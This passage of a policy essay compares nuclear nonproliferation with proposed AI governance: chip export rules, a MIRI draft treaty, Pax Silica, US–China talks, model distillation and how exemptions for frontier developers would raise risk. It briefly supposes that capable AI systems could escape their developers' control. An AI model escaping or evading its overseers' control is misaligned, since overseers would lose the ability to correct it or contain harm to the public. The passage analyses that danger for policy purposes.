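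The nonproliferation part leaves the leading powers' own AI alone. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways to keep weaponisable AI from rogue actors:

- Governments track advanced chips from sale to disposal and stop smuggling, with help from features that report a chip's location.
- Developers protect model weights, the files of numbers that contain what a model has learned, because a thief who copies them has the model.
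- AI companies detect and refuse dangerous requests, as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

This resembles a suppliers' cartel more than the NPT, since the people it restrains have no part in negotiating it. The suppliers also decide who counts as a rogue, and they are unlikely to apply that label to a useful friend.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their plan partly by criticising the alternatives. They expect a voluntary pause to fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because no state could verify that the others had stopped. They also reject an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first, because China could see the site by satellite and would probably react before the programme finished.

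### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wrote a full draft agreement for governments that have come to see superintelligence as a danger to everyone. Under the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition and accept the same limits as its other members.

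The draft sets those limits by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level that leading developers had passed by 2023, and requires monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would also have to place any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would track the chips and check how their owners use them.

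The MIRI researchers call their thresholds guesses that need further study. They add that a real treaty might leave such numbers out, just as the NPT left the details of inspection to agreements between each country and the IAEA. A fixed threshold would become too lenient over time, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that once took eight times as many. Someone would have to keep lowering the limit, which would give them a good deal of power over the members.

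India, Israel and Pakistan avoided the NPT's obligations by not joining. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes the first article of a draft treaty to ban superintelligence that would make this kind of escape harder. Each party would have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent the development of superintelligence in states that have not joined. The article does not define which measures are reasonable, so in practice the parties strong enough to take them would probably decide.

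The same work finds a gap in the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, it does not follow that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must adopt one now, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two claims much less fully. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a pause without verification is toothless, but this applies less well to the MIRI draft, which relies heavily on verification. However, the draft requires the two leading AI powers to give up the technology they are competing over, and neither government has offered to do so.

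### The three tiers and the deals that replaced them

The United States has already tried a formal hierarchy of countries for AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did this through the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the rule as the culmination of a protective approach that accelerated with the October 2022 export controls.

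The top tier contained the United States and eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier contained China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could buy hardly any. All other countries were in the middle tier. Each had a cap on imports, which buyers could exceed if they met American security conditions. The rule was meant to spread American AI among trusted buyers without letting large numbers of chips reach China.

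The middle tier caused the most resentment. It included Israel, India, Singapore, all the Gulf states, and the NATO allies Poland and Portugal. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

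The administration turned to deals with individual countries, and Trump announced the first large ones on a visit to the Gulf that month. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The administration argued that rich buyers would build their data centres anyway and that American technology should be in them. Critics feared that Chinese companies would end up using the chips.

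The tiers were unequal but public, so a government could look up its rank and object, as several did. When each sale depends on a deal, a government has more room to bargain but cannot know in advance what terms it will get.

### The rules in force in December 2026

An export rule that covers only shipments has a large gap, because a company can use a chip without owning it. A Chinese firm that cannot import the best processors can rent time on them in Malaysia over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, as a way to close this gap. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

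Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that the receiving data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share work across a network count as one, which prevents an operator from splitting a Chinese customer's computing among several small sites. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

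The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries that Washington considers risky, which together include China, Russia and most of the Gulf states. It extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau fears that buyers will divert chips. But companies with American headquarters do not need a licence to receive chips in those five countries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Unlike the privileges in the nuclear rules, which belong to states, this one belongs to firms.

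The same document formally repeals most of the 2025 rule, including its special control on model weights. American controls are therefore stronger on chips than on models, although Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to protect both.

*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) objects to the choice of countries and the cost to companies, and questions whether the bureau has the staff to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster adds that some of its statements about the legality of past rentals to Chinese companies are open to challenge. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

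China is the main target, yet it can still buy some advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. Offering second-best chips gives Washington little leverage over a buyer that would rather accept worse ones than depend on an American licence.

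### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would get simpler licences.

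The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. The draft leaves open the kind of remote use that Washington has just restricted. Washington wants to keep Chinese companies away from computing power, while Beijing wants to keep control of technology that Chinese companies have developed. The draft is weak as a safety measure because it governs where a model goes but does not limit how capable a Chinese developer may make it. Beijing could also grant licences more readily to its partners, as any licensing state can.

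### Pax Silica

The nearest AI counterpart to the Nuclear Suppliers Group is Pax Silica, which the US State Department started in December 2025. Its members cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to energy. The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported 24 members in June 2026. The European Union also joined that month to improve coordination among "trusted allies and partners", according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers call it a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

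On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. The declaration opposes economic coercion and unauthorised transfers of technology without naming China, and it leaves open how governments will carry it out. In March the State Department had announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for the initiative, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had provided.

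Five of the nine partners (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates) had been in the middle tier of the 2025 rule. They went from customers subject to caps to founding partners in less than two years, much faster than any state has moved up in the nuclear order. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the initiative seeks to combat unauthorised transfer or misuse, which critics of the Gulf deals had worried about. Signing did not guarantee easier terms. On the day Singapore signed, the Commerce Department released the rule that made it one of five countries with new licence requirements.

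Pax Silica could help to keep chips from outsiders, but it does little to restrain its own members. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration under the initiative that favours "pro-growth policies" over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Chinese critics object to the exclusion. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the group an "exclusive small circle". It argues that AI depends on collaboration across borders, that the members' own companies will lose markets if China is excluded, and that a few countries cannot define AI governance for all humanity. Beijing weakened the last point by proposing its own national controls a month earlier, but states outside both arrangements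 could make it more credibly.

### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Before the next meeting, Bessent said that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and needed to avoid misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

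Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. He did not describe any way to check compliance. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit how powerful the technology may become. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China.

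The incident channel is also vague. Officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union moved from discussing nuclear danger to writing rules for other countries. Washington and Beijing have announced no such rules for AI, so their talks do not yet amount to collusion in Coe and Vaynman's sense.

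The United Nations has the widest membership and the least power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts to summarise the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. It also created a dialogue among governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Supporters value the two bodies because they give a voice to countries that have no leading AI companies or chip factories. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. People who want strict limits object that neither body can inspect a data centre or deny anyone chips.

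| Plan or measure | Who makes the rules | Who is bound | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Nobody; each power sets its own limits | Any state that seeks dominance through AI | Rivals able to sabotage it |
| MIRI draft | The coalition, led by the US and China | All members, and in effect non-members | Inspectors, then member states |
| American chip rule | The US government | Exporters and data centres worldwide | The Commerce Department |
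| Chinese draft | The Chinese government | Exporters of the listed technologies | The commerce ministry |
| Pax Silica | The US and its chosen partners | Members, by political commitment | Each member, through its own laws |
| US–China talks | The two governments | The two governments | Nobody so far |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members | Nobody | Nobody |

### The case against the nuclear model

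Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, American specialists in military technology, reject the nuclear comparison in their 2025 article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. Armies, hospitals and banks use it for different purposes with different dangers, so Horowitz and Kahn prefer separate rules for each field to a single regime.

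The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments could not enforce nonproliferation for long, because knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and matching any given model keeps getting cheaper. Trying to enforce it would also concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, such as fixing vulnerable software and strengthening defences against disease, so that society can withstand misuse when it happens.

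Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that AI does have a counterpart to uranium. Advanced chips are scarce, physical and hard to make, and China's difficulty in replacing American ones suggests that denial can work for some years. The comparison weakens after the sale, because chips, unlike enriched uranium, can be used over the internet. The November rule exists because companies were doing this. Thieves who stole model weights could also run the model as soon as they found enough chips, whereas a stolen centrifuge design would still take years to turn into a plant.

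Inspectors also have a firmer standard for nuclear material than they would for AI. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount changes little from year to year. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to make a dangerous model, and the amount probably falls as methods improve.

States denied advanced chips would also give up more than the states restrained by the NPT, which renounced the bomb but kept their right to nuclear power. A country without these chips loses much of AI's civilian value along with the military danger, so compliance is a much greater sacrifice and an exemption is much more valuable. This objection is strongest against plans that ration chips among ordinary states. It is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave existing AI in use, although even that ban has to limit computing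 power that civilian developers also want.

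## How exceptions would work in an AI regime

Suppose governments agreed that nobody should train AI models above some level of capability. An exception might let a national laboratory, an ally's data centre or a single company do so anyway. The theories of the nuclear order suggest who might get an exception and how far its effects might spread, but each theory depends on conditions that AI may not meet.

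### Collusion needs a shared fear

Collusion requires two or more powers that each fear the spread of the technology more than they value equipping an ally with it. Two governments could do much of the work, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI development.)

The United States and China have so far shown more fear of each other than of third countries. Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The dialogue they set up that month is only meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in the official wording (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen two months later, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to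 remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne).

The superpowers of the 1960s already had nuclear weapons when they agreed to keep other countries from getting them, and the NPT let them keep every warhead. The United States and China are still competing to build the most capable AI. A common limit would require the United States to give up a lead of about seven months, the figure used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how such limits might end. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download, which the Chinese government would probably stop if it feared diffusion above all.

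Even if both powers came to share that fear, each would need to detect the other's exceptions. A reactor is hard to hide from satellites, but a power could give an ally a copy of a model, or time on its own computers, without building anything visible. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the main check on favouritism is that the rival may respond in kind, so it works only if the rival finds out.

### Inhibition needs chips and cloud access

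A single dominant state can restrain others only if they need something from it. For AI, that is mainly advanced chips and the cloud services that rent them out. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and the United States uses export controls to restrict who can buy the best of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate excludes computers that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China. Smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2024, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions needed to close most of the gap.

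Providing cloud access gives the enforcer more lasting control than selling chips does, because the owner can cut off a customer at any time. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to extend that control to chips already abroad. Morrison Foerster explain that it also applies when a data centre switches to serving Chinese customers after the original export.

This leverage is weakest against China, the country Washington worries about most. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least on paper, after tighter American controls interrupted Nvidia's sales. States that still buy American chips, many of them friends, are easier to restrain. Miller found the same pattern with nuclear sanctions, which worked best on states that depended on the United States. But the chip buyers are also good customers, which gives Washington a commercial reason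 to exempt them.

Unlike nuclear arsenals, which belong to governments, most AI computing power belongs to companies, so an American limit on frontier AI would have to bind American firms first. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. This makes enforcement easier in one way, because Washington can regulate these firms by ordinary law, and because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from a few cloud companies that inspectors could check. But the firms are also a large part of what makes the United States dominant in AI. The first request for an exception might well come from one of them rather than from an ally.

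### An exception that others can copy

India's waiver let India import reactor fuel but gave Pakistan no fuel. An exception for an AI developer would be harder to contain, because a thief can copy a model's weights repeatedly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a US export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but that control is no longer in force.

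Developers can also learn from another company's model without stealing it, by training a weaker model on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, is common and often legitimate, but American companies forbid competitors to use their models this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the three, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

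In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, and the agencies speak for an American government that wants to justify those controls, so evidence from the Chinese side is useful. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). The same investigation, in Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several in the developers'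 progress.

Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's full reasoning and showing only a summary. But *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that a weaker model still gained some capability when trained on such summaries from commercial models. A determined imitator could do better by picking out the most instructive answers.

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That lag is short given that the leaders spend far more, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined (Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026)). Distillation may explain part of why the lag is so short, but so may talent and published research. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so chip controls also limit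 distillation. That is a fair defence of the controls, but the leaders' advantage still lasts only a few months.

Distillation would spread the effects of an exception. If an exempt developer sold access to its model, developers without an exception could train on the model's answers and gain some of its ability without exceeding their computing limit. To prevent this, the exempt developer would have to restrict the model to itself and its most trusted customers, which would remove much of the commercial reason for wanting the exception.

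Finke notes that better data and methods let AI keep improving under a fixed cap on computing. An exception would therefore also widen over time, even if its terms stayed the same. If a waiver allows ten times the ordinary limit and the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years the waiver allows a model as capable as one that would have needed eighty times the limit at the start. To prevent this, regulators would have to keep cutting the waiver, and its holder would have a reason to fight each cut.

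### A bargain needs benefits that can be withheld

In Verdier's account, the nuclear powers recruited members with benefits that outsiders could not easily get elsewhere. Several AI proposals rely on the same idea. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, reports that shared AI technology and favourable trade terms could attract states that are not at the forefront. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which advanced chips would be the controlled material. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised their use (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

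Free models weaken this kind of bargain. Suppose a state would gain 4 by running its own forbidden programme. Access to the best permitted model is worth 10 to it, and a free model is worth 5. Excluding the state from the best model takes away 5, which is more than the 4 it would gain from its own programme, so it joins. If the free model improves until it is worth 8, exclusion takes away only 2, and the regime needs a further sanction of at least 2. Chips are a better inducement than models because nobody can download a chip, but they stop working once another supplier sells good enough substitutes.

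### When the owner's intentions matter less

Enforcers have often gone easier on nuclear programmes in countries they trusted. This made some sense, because a bomb is dangerous mainly when its owner decides to use it. Many people who want to limit frontier AI fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape its developer's control, and the MIRI draft is meant to be strong enough to stop anyone from creating superintelligence by accident. If accidents are the main danger, a trusted country's good intentions are a poor reason to exempt it, and the skill of its engineers matters far more.

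People who worry more about engineered pandemics or cyberattacks still have good reason to ask who owns the system. Finke lists both kinds of danger and observes that governments may weigh them differently. Those governments would disagree about who deserves an exception, with one wanting proof that a developer can control its models and another wanting proof that the developer is on its side. The agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions applies to both countries' machines, which is a small sign that Washington and Beijing see some danger in the systems themselves.

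### Counting the exempt developers

The number of exceptions matters even if every developer is careful. Suppose each exempt developer has a 2% chance every year of a serious leak or loss of control, and that these chances are independent. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is

1 − 0.98^(10*n*).

The 2% is invented, so the table also shows the result for a yearly chance of 0.4%.

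| Exempt developers | Ten-year chance at 2% a year each | Ten-year chance at 0.4% a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% |
| 2 | 33% | 8% |
| 3 | 45% | 11% |
| 5 | 64% | 18% |
| 10 | 87% | 33% |

With ten developers instead of two, each would have to be about five times as safe to keep the total risk the same. An enforcer that judges each application separately may miss this, because each new developer can look acceptable by itself.

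The assumption of independence is doubtful because developers use similar methods and the same few brands of chip, so one flaw could affect many of them. If all ten would either fail together or not at all, the ten-year chance of failure would be 18%, the same as for one developer, but a failure would be much worse. The yearly chance would probably change too, since it could fall as security improves or rise as models become more capable and more worth stealing. The calculation also treats a minor theft and a lasting catastrophe alike, and it leaves out the danger of giving one or two developers enormous power.

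It also assumes that refusing an exception prevents the programme. Suppose two developers are already exempt and a third state asks for an exception. Granting it raises the ten-year chance from 33% to 45%. If the enforcer refuses and the state starts a secret programme, whose yearly risk is 5% because it gets no outside help or inspection, the chance rises to 60%. With these numbers, refusal is safer only if the chance that it leads to a secret programme is below about 46%. An enforcer that can find hidden data centres therefore has less reason to grant exceptions.

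### Four ways to handle exceptions

The simplest rule is to allow no exceptions. The MIRI draft comes close, since the United States and China would accept the same limits as everyone else. No state could point to an exception granted to another state's ally, and inspectors would not have to tell a permitted giant training run from a forbidden one. The best objection is that strong states may refuse any regime that binds them equally. Trump's position in Shenzhen makes this a practical concern. Even if strong states signed, they might not comply fully. Finke expects that, unless members can physically halt one another's AI development, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If the two strongest states stayed out and ran one developer each, the risk in the illustration would be 33%, the same as if the treaty had exempted them. Negotiators could at least ask for inspections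 in return for a formal exemption. If inspections halved each developer's yearly risk, the total would fall to 18%. But the two states might accept the exemption and refuse the inspectors, much as the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their facilities to open to inspection.

Written criteria would let any developer qualify by meeting published standards. The United States tried this for chips in 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an authorisation for data centres in countries that otherwise needed a licence, provided the operators took certain security measures and met other criteria. With written criteria, a rejected applicant can see what it has to change, and an enforcer has to justify turning down a rival that meets the standard. Governments can still write criteria that favour their friends or exclude other countries, as the NSG's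 2011 criteria excluded India. The more serious problem is that even fair criteria may exempt too many developers, because if ten meet the standard, all ten are exempt. Finke also warns that if a limit can be relaxed once certain conditions are met, companies would work to satisfy the wording of those conditions whatever their purpose, and that the conditions easiest to verify are often poor measures of the actual danger. Both problems would also affect criteria for exceptions.

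A time-limited waiver with inspection avoids a permanent privilege, because the holder must apply again and inspectors can report what it did under the waiver. Finke considers a fixed term simple and easy to verify, but notes that developers who expect a limit to lapse can prepare for that day, and that a renewal gives lobbyists a date to campaign around. For a state that wants to leave the whole agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. The other members would then have time to respond before an outsider overtook them. The best objection to a waiver is that its holder keeps what it has learned. When the waiver ends, inspectors can watch a data centre shut down, but they cannot prove that nobody kept a copy of the weights. Waivers are therefore safer for running an existing model on supervised computers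 than for training a more capable one. The yearly certificates for Pakistan also show that an enforcer may keep renewing a waiver for as long as it needs the holder.

Shared access would let states use an advanced system, so they would not need to build their own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes proposals for joint international laboratories, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours an American-led project whose members would use the model remotely or receive a licensed copy. Remote use keeps the weights in one place, though users could still try to distil the model. Licensed copies would let members keep using the model if the host cut them off, but each copy would give thieves another target.

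If an American-led project replaced nine allied programmes while China kept one of its own, there would be two developers instead of a possible ten, and the illustrated risk would fall from 87% to 33%. That depends on the allies closing their programmes and relying on Washington to keep the service running through later elections and quarrels. An ally that doubted Washington would do so would have a good reason to keep a programme in reserve, as West Germany and South Korea once wanted to do with the bomb.
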